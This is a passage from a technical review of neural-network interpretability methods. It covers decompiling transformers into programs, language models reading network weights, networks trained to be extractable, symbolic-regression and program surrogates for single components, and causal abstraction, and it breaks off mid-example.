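The eight algorithmic successes include sorting, counting and several kinds of copying. The program for copying a string without repeated symbols first stores, at each position, the symbol that came before it. To choose the next output, it finds the position whose stored symbol matches the current symbol and copies the symbol at that position. If the string is "14 23 6 9" and the last output was 23, it finds the 6, which has 23 stored with it, and outputs 6. Researchers had already found attention heads that work this way in language models, and call them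 induction heads.

The three failures were copying strings with repeated symbols, adding binary numbers, and deciding whether the number of 1s is even.

Some of the nine successes on formal languages provide little evidence about the method because the languages are so simple. The program for the language of strings that contain only 1s is a constant. Two other programs only look up which symbols can follow the current one and don't use attention.

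The link between whether a network generalises and whether it can be decompiled also weakened slightly when Huang and colleagues trained ten networks with different random seeds on each of the eight algorithmic tasks. In one copying task, all ten networks generalised but only seven could be decompiled. In a task with three interleaved strings, none of the ten generalised, but two could be decompiled.

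### Does a failure mean that there is no program?

Huang and colleagues think the method's failures on networks that don't generalise reveal something about transformers rather than a weakness in the method. They think such networks probably rely on many entangled heuristics, so there is no short program to find. Some of their evidence supports this. When they kept the original layer normalisation and only pruned connections, most of the networks that had failed still needed a large share of their connections to reach 90% match accuracy.

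Six networks were almost perfect on inputs of up to 50 symbols but failed on long ones. A program that has to match them on long inputs must reproduce their errors, which may follow no simple rule. Huang and colleagues therefore ran another experiment in which they repeated the procedure but required a match only up to length 50. They could now decompile three of the six networks, but still not the other three, although those were also almost always right on these inputs.

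The five networks that generalised but could not be decompiled are harder to reconcile with the authors' view. One of them had learned the bracket language with a maximum depth of three, with 100% accuracy at every length tested. The method succeeded for depths two, four and twelve. Changing the limit in the depth-four program from four units to three gives a short program that matches this network. The method failed to find it because replacing the divisor in layer normalisation with a constant changed the network's outputs too much.

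This doesn't prove that the network internally runs the depth-three version of the program. It may use layer normalisation to do something quite different. But the failure cannot show that the network's behaviour has no short description. It is also only weak evidence that the network's internal computation is complicated, because a simple computation could also depend on a division that changes with the input. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their method may miss a short program for this reason, or because an MLP cannot be split, though they consider this uncommon. On formal languages, it may explain up to five failures in 14.

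Theory gives a separate reason to expect failure in one of these five cases, the language of strings over 0, 1 and 2 in which only 2s follow the last 0. Earlier work had shown that C-RASP, a version of RASP based on counting and comparing counts, cannot express this language. Huang and colleagues prove that C-RASP is equivalent to a restricted form of D-RASP with rounded numbers and no access to positions. The network may therefore not have learned a fully general solution, even though it did well on the test strings, which were not designed to be difficult.

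The successes are more informative than the failures, because a success produces a program that anyone can test against the network, while a failure could have several causes. The results come only from small, single-task networks. Huang and colleagues think it unlikely that a simple RASP program could describe a whole language model, though such programs might describe parts of one. Other researchers avoid this difficulty by restricting networks during training or by fitting programs to single attention heads.

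### Decompilation by language models

Language models can now do some decompilation. In November 2026, researchers at MIT reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could write the weights of a network that plays the video game Breakout, in a single reply and without running any code. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment and then tested the reverse task, turning weights into code.

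Two language models, Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, were given the weights of Astra's network, along with the rules and source code of the game. They could analyse the weights with Python but were told not to run any part of the network or simulate the game. Each wrote a Python program within about six minutes. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. If those states were a random sample, the rate of disagreement would be below about 0.006% with 95% confidence.

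The two models also gave the same explanation of how the network works. Two hidden nodes track the ball's direction, and four predict the column where it will land. The next layer moves the paddle towards that column. The network ignores the bricks. This explanation matches the design Astra had described when it wrote the weights.

Like the transformers that Tracr compiles, this network began as a program. Only 4% of its weights are nonzero, and many of these are so large that the nodes act as on/off switches. In a network trained on the same game by reinforcement learning, nearly all the weights are in use, and their median size is 0.08. Writing weights by hand worked much less well when there was no obvious program to translate. Astra's networks for recognising handwritten digits were right about 50% of the time, compared with 97% for a trained network of the same design.

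Goworek and colleagues also trained networks on three games that were not in the original experiment, and asked Astra what each network had learned to do. This time Astra had only the weights and no tools. It made three attempts per game and recovered the board's layout every time. In a version of Whac-A-Mole, for example, it located all nine holes.

The layout is easy to read from the first layer. Each input stands for one kind of object in one cell of a 10 × 10 grid. If an object never appears in a cell, training doesn't change the weights from that input, so they keep their small starting values. A person can see much the same thing in a simple heat map of the first layer.

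Astra mostly missed the rules that don't depend on position. In Whac-A-Mole, the player hits a mole by choosing the "do nothing" action, but Astra concluded that the player collects moles by stepping on them. In another game, the player is an asteroid falling towards a spaceship that shoots at it. Astra never worked out that the ship fires the bullets, and identified the game as Frogger all three times. It did better on a game where "up" and "down" fire shots. In one of three attempts, it noticed that the player never leaves the middle row even though the weights for "up" and "down" are strong, and inferred that these actions must fire at targets above and below.

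The contrast between written and trained networks is suggestive, but the two tests also differed in other ways. For the Breakout network, the language models had Python and the rules of the game, and they had to reproduce the network's choices. For the trained networks, Astra had neither, and it had to describe the game. Some of what Astra missed may not be in the weights, because a network can learn to dodge bullets without representing where they come from. But Astra also misread when the Whac-A-Mole network chooses "do nothing", which the weights must encode because it is part of the network's behaviour.

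## Networks trained so that a program or formula can be extracted

When an attempt to decompile a normally trained network fails, the network may still have a short program. Some researchers avoid this uncertainty by restricting the network's design or training so that the finished network can always be translated exactly into a program or formula. However, the translation then describes a network built to be readable rather than a normally trained one.

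### Transformer Programs

Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023), in *Learning Transformer Programs*, applied this idea to transformers. A Transformer Program keeps each named variable in its own dimensions of the residual stream, as Tracr's compiled transformers do. In an ordinary transformer, the outputs of different heads and MLPs can overlap there. A Transformer Program's first variables are the token and its position, and each head or MLP reads a few existing variables and adds a new one.

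An attention head has three gates, each of which selects one variable. The head compares the first variable at the current position with the second variable at other positions, using a table of zeros and ones that specifies which value of the second matches each value of the first. It then copies the third variable from the nearest matching position, or from the start marker if nothing matches. Another kind of head counts the matching positions instead. An MLP works as a lookup table.

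One such program reads sequences like "a1b2b2a" and outputs the number that followed the final letter when it appeared earlier, which is 1 here. Its two heads form an induction head. The first stores the previous symbol at each position, and the second uses this to find the 1 that followed the earlier "a".

Gradient-based training needs choices that can change gradually, so it cannot directly adjust a gate that selects exactly one variable. Friedman and colleagues therefore give each option i a score φᵢ and mix the options with the weights

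wᵢ = exp((φᵢ + gᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp((φⱼ + gⱼ)/τ)

where each g is random noise and τ is the temperature. If two options have scores of 2 and 1 after the noise, their weights are 58% and 42% at τ = 3, but almost exactly 100% and 0% at τ = 0.01. Training lowers the temperature step by step. At the end, each gate keeps only its highest-scoring option, and a converter prints the network as Python code.

Friedman and colleagues found Transformer Programs with more than 99% accuracy on five of seven algorithmic tasks with short inputs. Standard transformers did better on most of the tasks, and on the hardest version their accuracy was more than 50 percentage points higher. For many tasks, a person can write a Transformer Program that is always right, but training doesn't find it. So the main obstacle seems to be the search for discrete choices, although the restricted operations may also matter.

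### Accuracy lost as choices become discrete

The printed code describes the final, discrete network, which can behave very differently from the mixed network earlier in training. Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026) measured this difference on several tasks in *What Accuracy Hides in Learned Transformer Programs*. Partway through training, while its choices were still mixed, one network that added numbers got 90.5% of its answers completely right. When Lee and colleagues made the choices discrete at that point, the extracted program got only 14.2% right. Further training at lower temperatures helped the network adapt, but it still ended at 56.1%.

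The outcome also depended on the random starting point. In the double histogram task, the network must output how many distinct values occur as often as the current one. All five networks in one experiment exceeded 99.8% accuracy with mixed choices, but after the choices became discrete, their accuracies were 32%, 77%, 92%, 97% and 100%.

### Errors that the code explains

Earlier studies of Transformer Programs scored each output symbol separately, so a program could score well even if most of its complete answers were wrong. Lee and colleagues trained 2,160 programs on nine tasks and also measured how often the complete answer was right. The best program for ranking values by frequency got 83% of symbols right but only 16% of complete answers. For addition, the figures were 75% and 3%.

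Even a perfect score on complete answers could be misleading. One program had to report, for each value in a list, how often that value occurs. It was right on every test example, but a verifier found that it failed on a list of seven 4s, answering six at every position. The code showed that the program had counted the 4s correctly but had no output label for seven, because the labels came from the training data and no training example had needed that answer. Only six of the 335,922 possible inputs need it, one for each value, so a random test can easily miss them all.

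Lee and colleagues then added training examples with larger counts and retrained five networks from scratch. All five were right on all 335,922 inputs. They had fixed more than the missing label, because a similar network had also failed on some lists with six copies of a value, even though it had a label for six.

The frequency-ranking program made a different kind of error. Given the list 1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4, it output 4, 4, 1 instead of 4, 3, 1. It had correctly counted four 4s, and the table shows how that count affected the choice of the second symbol.

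| Contribution to the score | Answer 3 | Answer 4 |
|---|---|---|
| All other contributions | 15.9 | 15.8 |
| Count of 4s | −8.6 | −1.4 |
| Total | 7.3 | 14.4 |

Without the count, the correct answer would have come slightly ahead. The error is therefore in the final scoring step, which still uses ordinary real-valued weights. A larger program trained on more examples with ties made a similar mistake, answering 4, 1, 1.

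This explains one wrong answer, but not how the program ranks values in general. Each of the two ranking programs has 96 learned components and more than 2,000 lines of code, and Lee and colleagues did not recover the full algorithm of either. Verification time also grew quickly with input length. For one double-histogram program, a solver took about 100 minutes to check all inputs with six values and did not finish within eight hours for seven. Running the program on all 279,936 seven-value inputs settled the question instead.

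### Neural NP4G

In *Learning Programs as Neural Networks for Generalization and Reuse*, Hara and Watanabe (2026) go further and accept a network only after proving that it computes the intended rule. Their system, Neural NP4G, learns relations between objects, such as "y is a grandparent of x" in a family or "a path leads from x to y" in a graph.

The network stores four values, each +1 or −1, for every object or pair of objects. A circuit with at most 12 hidden nodes updates these values and can use information about other objects, such as whether any neighbour has a certain value or how many do. Training determines the circuit's connections and their weights. The same circuit applies to every object, so the network can run on a family or graph of any size.

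Once a circuit passes the proof, Neural NP4G freezes it and adds it to a library, so later circuits can use its output as an input. Hara and Watanabe chose 14 tasks and made ten attempts at each. They produced a verified circuit in 74 of 100 attempts at the ten primary tasks and in 22 of 40 attempts at the four auxiliary tasks, which supply building blocks. Every task had at least one success, so the library covers all 14. The rates for later tasks depend on this particular library, because every attempt at a task reused the same earlier circuits.

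### From a circuit to a formula

To extract a formula, Neural NP4G divides all possible inputs into cases, each with a logical condition. For each case, it computes an interval that must contain the circuit's output. At every step, it rounds the lower end down and the upper end up, so rounding errors cannot exclude the true value. An output of 0 or more means "true", and a negative output means "false".

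One circuit computes whether a person has a father. Its output lies between −8.4355 and −8.4354 if the person has none, and between 15.3924 and 15.3925 if the person has one. The extracted formula is therefore "there is some y who is the father of x".

Counting could create infinitely many cases, because a graph can have any number of vertices. Neural NP4G avoids this by capping the total at 8. Each object that meets the condition adds about 0.48 to the total, so all counts of 17 or more reach the cap and form a single case.

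This check is sound, meaning that any formula it accepts matches the circuit on every allowed input. This holds because the cases cover all these inputs and each interval contains the true value. But the check is incomplete, because it can be inconclusive for a correct circuit. For example, suppose a value h lies between 0 and 1, and a later step computes h − h. The result is always 0, but treating the two intervals as independent gives a range from −1 to 1. If the range at the final output contains both negative and positive numbers, the check cannot establish whether the output is "true" or "false". It can also run out of time or memory.

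An extracted formula isn't necessarily readable. The raw formula for deciding whether a vertex has a red neighbour had 355,428 characters before simplification reduced it to a short rule.

### Proving that two formulas agree

Neural NP4G then has to compare the extracted formula with the target. Let Reachₖ(x, y) mean that a path of one to k edges leads from x to a different vertex y. For paths of up to six edges, the two formulas were

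- target: Reach₄(x, y), or for some z, Reach₄(x, z) and Reach₂(z, y)
- learned: Reach₄(x, y), or for some z, Reach₂(x, z) and Reach₄(z, y)

The proof shows that whenever one formula is true, so is the other. It first expands each formula into patterns of edges, such as

x → a → b → c → d → e → y

For each pattern, it builds every smallest graph that fits, including those where two letters stand for the same vertex, and checks that the other formula is also true in each graph. These small graphs are enough because neither formula requires an edge to be missing, so adding vertices or edges can't make a true formula false.

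In this pattern, the learned formula splits the path at b and the target splits it at d. If d differs from both x and y, the target's second part is true. If d is x, then Reach₄(x, d) is false, but the short path x → e → y makes the target's first part true. If d is y, the first four edges lead from x to y. Repeating the procedure in the other direction completes the proof, which holds for graphs of any size.

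Only two of the ten attempts at this task passed, although the ten networks together got 97.6% of the test answers right. Across all tasks, 44 attempts failed. In 18 of these, the final circuit was wrong on some known input. The other 26 produced a formula that the comparison could not handle, often because the formula required an edge or relation to be absent.

Two of these undecided circuits made no errors on the test graphs but turned out to be wrong. They were meant to detect vertices with exactly one or exactly two outgoing edges, but they also required a non-red vertex somewhere in the graph. Each test vertex had a 25% chance of being red, so even among graphs with only ten vertices, about one in a million is entirely red.

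### Counterexamples as training data

A failed proof can also improve training, because it may supply an input on which the circuit is wrong. Hara and Watanabe tested this on two simpler tasks, with ten runs each. Adding these counterexamples to the training data raised the number of verified circuits from five to eight for reversing a graph's edges, and from two to five for making every edge run both ways.

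Weaker checks accepted more circuits, including some that were wrong. One check tested only general properties of the target, such as whether adding edges could ever turn a "true" into a "false". With feedback, it accepted all ten circuits on each task, but four were wrong on the first task and eight on the second.

The full check needs the target formula, so these experiments produce a network that provably implements a rule someone has already written down, rather than discovering an unknown one. The proof also assumes exact arithmetic, but a computer's rounding could change an answer when a value is very close to 0.

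### Certified Boolean networks

In *Certifiably Interpretable Training of ReLU-MLPs for Boolean Tasks with Guaranteed Truth-Table Generalization*, Ghoukasian and Kratsios (2026) first learn a logical formula from examples and then build a ReLU network from it, which reverses the usual order. The inputs are strings of 0s and 1s, and the training data contain the correct outputs for some of them.

Their algorithm estimates how often flipping each input bit changes the output, and selects the few bits that matter most. It finds a compact formula in those bits as a first prediction. It then looks for a second formula that predicts where the first is wrong, and combines the two with XOR. For example, if the first formula is wrong exactly when x₁ and x₂ are both 1, the correction is "x₁ and x₂". Further rounds correct the remaining errors.

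The algorithm then replaces each logical operation with a few ReLU nodes. If s is the sum of k inputs, each 0 or 1, then

AND = r(s − k + 1) − r(s − k)

OR = r(s) − r(s − 1)

Both are the parallel clipping network applied to a sum. For two inputs with sum s, r(s) − 2r(s − 1) gives XOR, where r(x) = max(0, x). Ghoukasian and Kratsios prove that the finished network agrees with the learned formula on every string of 0s and 1s.

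The certificate lists the bits and the formula from each round, and the group of nodes that computes each operation. It does not assign a separate meaning to every hidden node. For example, if three inputs of an OR are all 1, its two nodes output 3 and 2, and only their difference, 1, is the truth value.

The certificate also doesn't show that the formula is right for the task. It covers only inputs of 0 and 1, and it may not hold after further training. Ordinary ReLU networks of similar size were more accurate in seven of 11 experimental settings, and the certified networks were more accurate in the other four. The certified networks did best when the output depended on eight bits and the algorithm could select eight at a time. With 1,000 examples, they reached 99.3% accuracy, compared with 72.7% for ordinary networks. When the algorithm could select only six bits at a time, the certified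 networks reached 91.8% even with every possible input in the training data, while ordinary networks reached 100%.

### What readable networks reveal about ordinary ones

A program that describes a network exactly can still be complicated. Friedman and colleagues examined a Transformer Program that sorts up to eight symbols and found about 300 lines of code, with many separate heuristics. For example, one head attends to a 1 when filling early positions and to a 4 when filling later ones. The D-RASP program for sorting, extracted from a normally trained transformer, has only five lines, though it is less exact and its lines contain large matrices. The comparison still suggests that restricting the architecture does not by itself lead to a simpler algorithm.

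Readable networks can show that a task doesn't require an unreadable one, at least at the accuracy they reach. They can also expose problems in the training data. An ordinary classifier that took its labels from the same counting examples would have no label for seven either. But readable networks cannot show which algorithm an ordinary network learned, because the restrictions that make them readable change both what a network can compute and what training tends to find.

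Li, Kratsios and colleagues (2026), in *Certifiable Boolean Reasoning Is Universal*, compared readable networks with ordinary ReLU networks. In the readable networks, each node applies one of the 16 possible logical operations to two inputs. Training adjusts the probability of each operation, and any sample from these probabilities is a valid Boolean circuit. After training on complete truth tables, the readable networks scored 97.1% on a measure that requires the whole table to be right, and the ReLU networks scored between 98.7% and 99.9%.

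Every node in the readable networks took at most two values across all inputs, as a node that holds a truth value must. Only about 20% of hidden nodes in the ordinary networks did so, which Li and colleagues take as a reason to doubt that such networks reason logically. The result shows that the ordinary networks reached similar accuracy with a different kind of internal computation. However, some nodes in Ghoukasian and Kratsios's certified networks would fail the same test, including the OR node that can output 0, 1, 2 or 3. A network can therefore compute logical operations exactly with groups of nodes, even when many individual nodes do not hold truth values.

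## Formulas and programs fitted to single parts of a network

A normally trained network may be too complicated for a short program even if some of its parts are simple. Researchers can therefore leave the network as it is and describe one part at a time, such as a single MLP or attention head. A formula or program that stands in for one part is a component surrogate. Making and testing one takes four steps:

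1. Run the network on many inputs and record what goes into the part and what comes out.
2. Search for a formula or program that reproduces the recorded outputs.
3. Put it in the part's place and leave the rest of the network unchanged.
4. Measure how much the network's behaviour changes.

This procedure fits the surrogate to recorded activations without using the part's weights, unlike the methods that decompile a whole network. The surrogate is therefore not guaranteed to fit on inputs that differ from the recorded ones.

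### Symbolic regression

Ordinary regression adjusts the constants in a formula whose form is fixed, such as y = ax + b. Symbolic regression also searches for the form. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Science with PySR and SymbolicRegression.jl* (Cranmer, 2023) describes PySR, an open-source program for symbolic regression.

PySR represents each formula as a tree. The tree for x · (y + 2) has five nodes. The top node multiplies its two branches, one holding x and the other adding y and 2. The search starts with several populations of small random trees. It repeatedly draws a few trees from a population, picks one that is accurate and simple, and changes a copy of it. A mutation alters, adds or removes a node, and a crossover swaps branches between two trees. The new tree then replaces the oldest one in the population.

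From time to time, PySR also simplifies the formulas and tunes their constants. It doesn't simplify after every change, because a redundant formula can lead to a useful one. For example, x·x − x·x is always 0, but changing one x to y gives x·x − x·y.

Without some limit, the search would favour ever longer formulas that fit the data slightly better. The traditional remedy is to minimise

prediction error + λ · (number of nodes)

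where λ sets the price of each node. PySR instead adjusts the penalty during the search, so that formulas of a given size score worse when that size has become common. This keeps simple and complex formulas in competition.

The search returns the most accurate formula found at each level of complexity. These formulas form a frontier, along which accuracy improves as complexity grows. To choose one, PySR can compare each formula j with the next simpler one on the frontier:

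score = −log(errorⱼ / errorⱼ₋₁) / (complexityⱼ − complexityⱼ₋₁)

The highest score goes to the formula that reduces the error most, in proportion, for each node it adds.

Symbolic regression can miss a good formula. The problem is NP-hard, and *Call for Action* (Aldeia, Cranmer and colleagues, 2025) compared 25 methods on 24 data sets and found that none was best on all of them.

### Force laws from a particle simulator

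In *SymTorch*, Tan, Soubki and Cranmer (2026) present a software library that automates the four steps, with PySR as the search method. In one case study, they trained networks to predict the accelerations of four particles moving in a plane. In each network, one MLP takes the properties of two particles and outputs a vector called a message. The network adds up the messages that reach a particle, and a second MLP turns the total into an acceleration.

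The messages should encode forces because both add up. The second MLP has to turn the sum of the messages to a particle into the sum of the corresponding forces, so it must be linear in the messages. If a message also has as many components as a force, which is two here, this relation can be inverted, and each message component must be a weighted sum of the force's components.

For particles joined by springs, SymTorch found this formula for one component:

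(1/r − 0.9995) · (1.856Δx + 0.886Δy) + 0.032

Here r is the distance between the particles, and Δx and Δy are its horizontal and vertical parts. Apart from small errors in the constants, this is a weighted sum of the two components of the force from a spring with a natural length of 1.

The next table shows part of the frontier for an inverse-square force. The letters a to d are fitted constants, and m₂ is the mass of the other particle. The power of r is 3 because each component of the force is 1/r² multiplied by a direction, Δx/r or Δy/r.

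| Complexity | Formula | Error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | a + b · Δx/r³ | 0.0687 | 0.10 |
| 14 | a + b · m₂Δx/r³ | 0.0513 | 0.15 |
| 16 | a + b · m₂(Δx + Δy)/r³ | 0.0260 | 0.34 |
| 18 | a + b · m₂(Δx + cΔy)/r³ | 0.0128 | 0.35 |
| 20 | a + b · (m₂ + d)(Δx + cΔy)/r³ | 0.0125 | 0.01 |

The rule selects the formula with complexity 18, which has the right form but omits the mass of the particle that receives the message. That mass cancels out because this network's messages represent accelerations instead of forces. The formula therefore describes what this part of the network computes, which differs slightly from the law that generated the data.

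The accuracy of the formulas depended on how Tan and colleagues trained the networks. They fitted formulas to two message components for each of four force laws, eight in all. When training limited the messages to two components, all eight formulas had broadly the right form, although some lacked one direction or contained a small extra constant. With 100 components and no other restriction, four of the eight were wrong.

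SymTorch also recovered the equations of the Lorenz system, a standard example of chaotic motion. In another test, it fitted a formula to an entire network, rather than a single part, trained on ten temperature measurements and the equation for heat flow. The recovered formula was sin(3.144x) · e^(−1.981t), and the exact solution is sin(πx) · e^(−1.974t).

In these examples a short formula was known to exist, and for the particles the researchers supplied helpful variables such as r. The selection rule worked less well on a small language model's answers to multiplication problems with three-digit numbers. The correct formula, xy, was on the frontier, but the rule preferred

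y · (x + 1/(1.66 − 31.3 sin x))

The sine of a three-digit whole number varies almost erratically from one number to the next, so the extra term is more likely to fit scattered errors than to reflect a step in the model's calculation.

### Replacing MLP layers in a language model

Tan and colleagues also replaced MLPs in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a language model with 28 layers. Each MLP's input and output are vectors of 1,536 numbers, far too many for symbolic regression, because the computation it needs grows exponentially with the number of input variables. So they compressed the vectors with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which the recorded vectors vary most. They kept 32 directions for the input and eight for the output, and fitted one formula to each output direction.

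They measured the damage by perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability that a model gives to the correct next token. A perplexity of 10 corresponds to the uncertainty of a choice among ten equally likely tokens. The unmodified model scored 10.79. The table shows how much perplexity rose with formulas, with the original MLPs running on compressed vectors, and with the MLPs deleted. The last column gives the increase in tokens processed per second with formulas.

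| MLPs changed | Formulas | Compression only | Deletion | Speed gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 2.4% |
| 3 | 1.65 | 1.65 | 2.25 | 7.4% |
| 5 | 3.42 | 4.27 | 4.56 | 12.6% |
| 7 | 6.38 | 10.06 | 9.26 | 18.7% |

The formulas did less harm than deletion at every level, so they capture something about the MLPs, but they avoided only a fifth to a third of the damage that deletion caused. Even that may overstate how well they did, because "deletion" meant replacing the MLP with an identity function, which returns its input unchanged. If the model still adds that output to the residual stream, this could do more damage than adding nothing.

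With formulas in up to three layers, perplexity rose by almost the same amount as with compression alone, which suggests that compression causes most of the increase. With seven layers, the formulas raised perplexity much less than the compressed MLPs did. Formulas that matched the compressed MLPs exactly would have raised it by the same amount, so the smaller increase comes from differences between the formulas and the MLPs. Lower perplexity therefore does not always mean a closer match.

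Tan and colleagues started with the layers that were easiest to replace, and all seven they replaced came from the middle of the model. The method could fail badly in other layers. In the second layer, compression alone raised perplexity by 4.8, and the formulas raised it by 1,982.

The practical gain is small. Deleting seven MLPs increased speed slightly more than replacing them with formulas, and saved the same amount of memory, about 19%. The version with five replaced layers has a perplexity of 14.21, the same as the smaller model Llama-3.2-1B, which runs 14% faster. That comparison is approximate because the two models tokenize text differently.

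The formulas are also probably not readable, and Tan and colleagues do not print any of them. Seven layers need 56 formulas. Each variable is a weighted sum of 1,536 coordinates and, unlike a distance or a mass, has no known meaning. The surrogate is compact, since the two projections for one layer contain about 61,000 numbers while the MLP has about 41 million weights, but a short formula explains little if nobody knows what its variables represent. Formulas with the same number of nodes can also differ in readability. As Tan and colleagues point out, sin(sin x) and x + 2 both have three nodes.

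### Python programs for attention heads

Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, avoid meaningless variables by writing programs that take ordinary text as input. The programs describe a head's attention matrix, which holds the weight each token gives to every token it can attend to.

They recorded these matrices on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, and gave a summary of each head's strongest weights to a language model, usually Claude Sonnet 4, which wrote a Python function to predict the matrix from the sentence. They then gave the model examples where the function did well or badly, and it revised the function once. The programs could use standard tools for analysing grammar. The final library has 1,664 programs, one for each head in four models, and cost about $150 to produce.

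To compare a predicted matrix Â with the real matrix A, Hayes and colleagues use an overlap score:

IoU(A, Â) = Σ min(Aᵢⱼ, Âᵢⱼ) / Σ max(Aᵢⱼ, Âᵢⱼ)

Both sums run over all pairs of tokens. Suppose a head gives three tokens the weights 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the program gives them 1, 0 and 0. The overlap is 0.7/1.3, or 54%. The score is stricter than it looks. Because the weights for each token sum to 1, an overlap of 69% means that the program puts about 82% of the attention where the head does.

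With the best program in the library for each head, the mean overlap was 69% for GPT-2, 74% for TinyLlama and 79% for Llama-3B. An appendix gives lower means for GPT-2 and TinyLlama, 61% and 67%. The fourth model, BERT, in which tokens can also attend to later tokens, was harder to fit.

Hayes and colleagues then replaced heads with programs, starting with the heads that had the highest overlap. With a quarter of the heads replaced, the lowest average increase in perplexity across GPT-2, TinyLlama and Llama-3B was 16%. Replacing heads with higher overlap generally raised perplexity less. On six multiple-choice benchmarks, 30% to 40% of the heads could be replaced without a significant drop in accuracy. But each benchmark had only 200 questions, so a single accuracy figure has a standard error of up to 3.5 percentage points.

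Even a perfect program of this kind would describe only where a head attends. The network's own weights would still determine what information the head moves. The program also works directly from the text, whereas the head works from a residual stream that all the earlier layers have shaped. The program therefore summarises the combined effect of those layers on the attention pattern, not the calculation inside the head.

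### Replaceable heads and removable heads

Hayes and colleagues conclude that their programs capture almost the full function of up to 30% to 40% of heads. They treat a program that can replace a head as a description of that head, but some of their own results are evidence against this.

For 95.8% of GPT-2's heads and 99.9% of TinyLlama's, the best program was one that the language model had written for a different head. Only about six heads in GPT-2 and one in TinyLlama kept their own program. Assigning programs at random from each model's library would have left about one such head per model. Near-duplicates in the library could explain part of this, since many heads behave alike. But TinyLlama's programs had a mean overlap of only 28% with the heads they were written for, compared with 67% for the best programs, so most of the original explanations were poor.

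If a program predicts the head's attention on new text, it doesn't matter how the program was produced. The language model's analysis of the head then adds little to the case for the program, which rests entirely on its overlap score and the replacement test. Other programs might pass the same tests, which is a general problem with descriptions of networks.

The replacement test is uninformative when a head has little effect. In TinyLlama, deleting up to about a quarter of all heads did as little harm to perplexity as replacing them with programs. Hayes and colleagues attribute this to attention sinks. A head's attention weights must sum to 1 even if no token is relevant, and many heads then put most of their weight on the first token. A program that does the same gets a high overlap score, and replacing the head with it is harmless because the head did almost nothing.

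Other evidence supports this explanation. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, deleted single heads from three language models and found that removing the heads that focused most on the first token had almost no effect on accuracy. Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, switched off more than 12% of heads on average across 14 models while keeping accuracy within one percentage point. They chose the heads separately for each input, because a head that is inactive on one text may be active on another. A program that fits a head on children's stories may therefore miss what the head does on other text.

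The controls support part of the claim. In one, Hayes and colleagues gave each head a program from a category other than its own, such as a grammatical program for a head that mostly attends to the first token. Perplexity rose by more than 1,000% before they had replaced 10% of the heads. So the network doesn't work with arbitrary attention patterns, and the matching programs are at least partly right. The categories overlap more than Hayes and colleagues had intended, but this should, if anything, have made the mismatched programs less harmful.

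Deletion is the more demanding control, because a wrong pattern can do more harm than no pattern. In GPT-2 and Llama-3B, programs raised perplexity less than deletion at every level tested, and in TinyLlama they did so once more than a quarter of the heads were replaced. In these cases the programs preserve some of the heads' contribution. Benchmark accuracy was nearly the same with programs as with deletion until about half of GPT-2's heads and a third of TinyLlama's were replaced or deleted, so the benchmarks provide little evidence about whether the programs are right in those two models.

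A further control would replace each head's attention with its average pattern, which does not depend on the text. *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?* (Hassid, Peng and colleagues, 2022) did this in BERT and similar models. Replacing half the attention matrices with constant ones caused little or no loss on most tasks, after a new classifier was trained on top. *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?* (Li, Tai and colleagues, 2026) fixed the attention patterns of a quarter of the heads in a small language model halfway through training. Perplexity ended only 0.77% higher than in an ordinary model, though the rest of the network could adapt during the remaining training.

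The fixed patterns of Li and colleagues follow a simple formula, in which the weight from position i to position j is proportional to

exp(α(j) + ρ(i − j))

where α gives a preference for each position and ρ a preference for each distance. For the same amount of training, this did less harm than deleting the same heads. Those heads therefore contributed something, even though their attention no longer depended on what the text said.

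Hayes and colleagues' replacement tests do not include this control. It matters most for programs described as following grammar or meaning. If a head attends from each verb to its subject, the correct program should do better than the head's average pattern, because the subject's position changes from sentence to sentence.

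## Matching the internal steps as well as the outputs

A program that can replace an attention head describes only one part of a network. To show that a whole network follows an algorithm, researchers match the algorithm's intermediate values to activations inside the network. They then check that changing one of these values in the algorithm has the same effect as changing the matching activations in the network.

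### Homomorphisms

Suppose a recurrent network decides whether a string has an even number of 1s by counting all the 1s. We can map this count to a state of the two-state graph for the same task, with even counts mapping to "even" and odd counts to "odd". The table shows what happens when the count is 4 and the next symbol is a 1.

| | Before | After reading a 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Network's count | 4 | 5 |
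| Graph's state | even | odd |

There are two routes from the top left to the bottom right. One can let the network compute and then translate 5 into "odd", or translate 4 into "even" and then let the graph compute. Both routes end at "odd", so mathematicians say that the diagram commutes. As an equation,

τ(N(h, x)) = A(τ(h), x)

where h is the network's state, x is the next symbol, N and A are the update rules of the network and the graph, and τ is the translation.

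A map that satisfies this equation for every state and symbol is a homomorphism, or structure-preserving map. *Presenting Neural Networks via Coherent Functors* (Pugh, Grundy and colleagues, 2026) uses the general definition for models of formal theories, which requires a commuting square for every operation. An isomorphism is a homomorphism that can be reversed without losing information. The translation above is not an isomorphism, because it maps counts of 0, 2 and 4 all to "even", and the original count can't be recovered. The graph is simpler than the network because it leaves out this information.

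For machines that read one symbol at a time, equal outputs guarantee a homomorphism. If a network produces the same outputs as the smallest automaton on every string, then two strings that lead to the same network state must produce the same outputs after every continuation. Each reachable network state therefore corresponds to exactly one state of the automaton. Equal outputs don't guarantee a homomorphism for an algorithm that computes several intermediate variables, because a network can produce the same outputs without computing those variables.

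### Causal abstraction

One can treat an algorithm as a causal model, which is a set of variables with a rule for computing each one from others. A neural network is also a causal model, with its neurons as variables. An intervention overrides one of the rules and sets a variable to a chosen value. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, call an algorithm A a constructive abstraction of a network N if

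τ(N with intervention i, run on x) = A with intervention τ(i), run on τ(x)

for every input x and every intervention i that τ can translate. This is again a commuting diagram, and τ is the alignment map. Causal abstraction is the general theory of such relations between a detailed causal model and a simpler one.

Researchers mostly use interchange interventions. They run the network on a base input, but replace one internal value with the value it has on a source input. They then make the matching replacement in the algorithm and compare the two outputs. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) defines a nested version, in which the inserted value can come from a run with another replacement.

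Take an algorithm with three binary inputs:

s = a AND b; output s OR c

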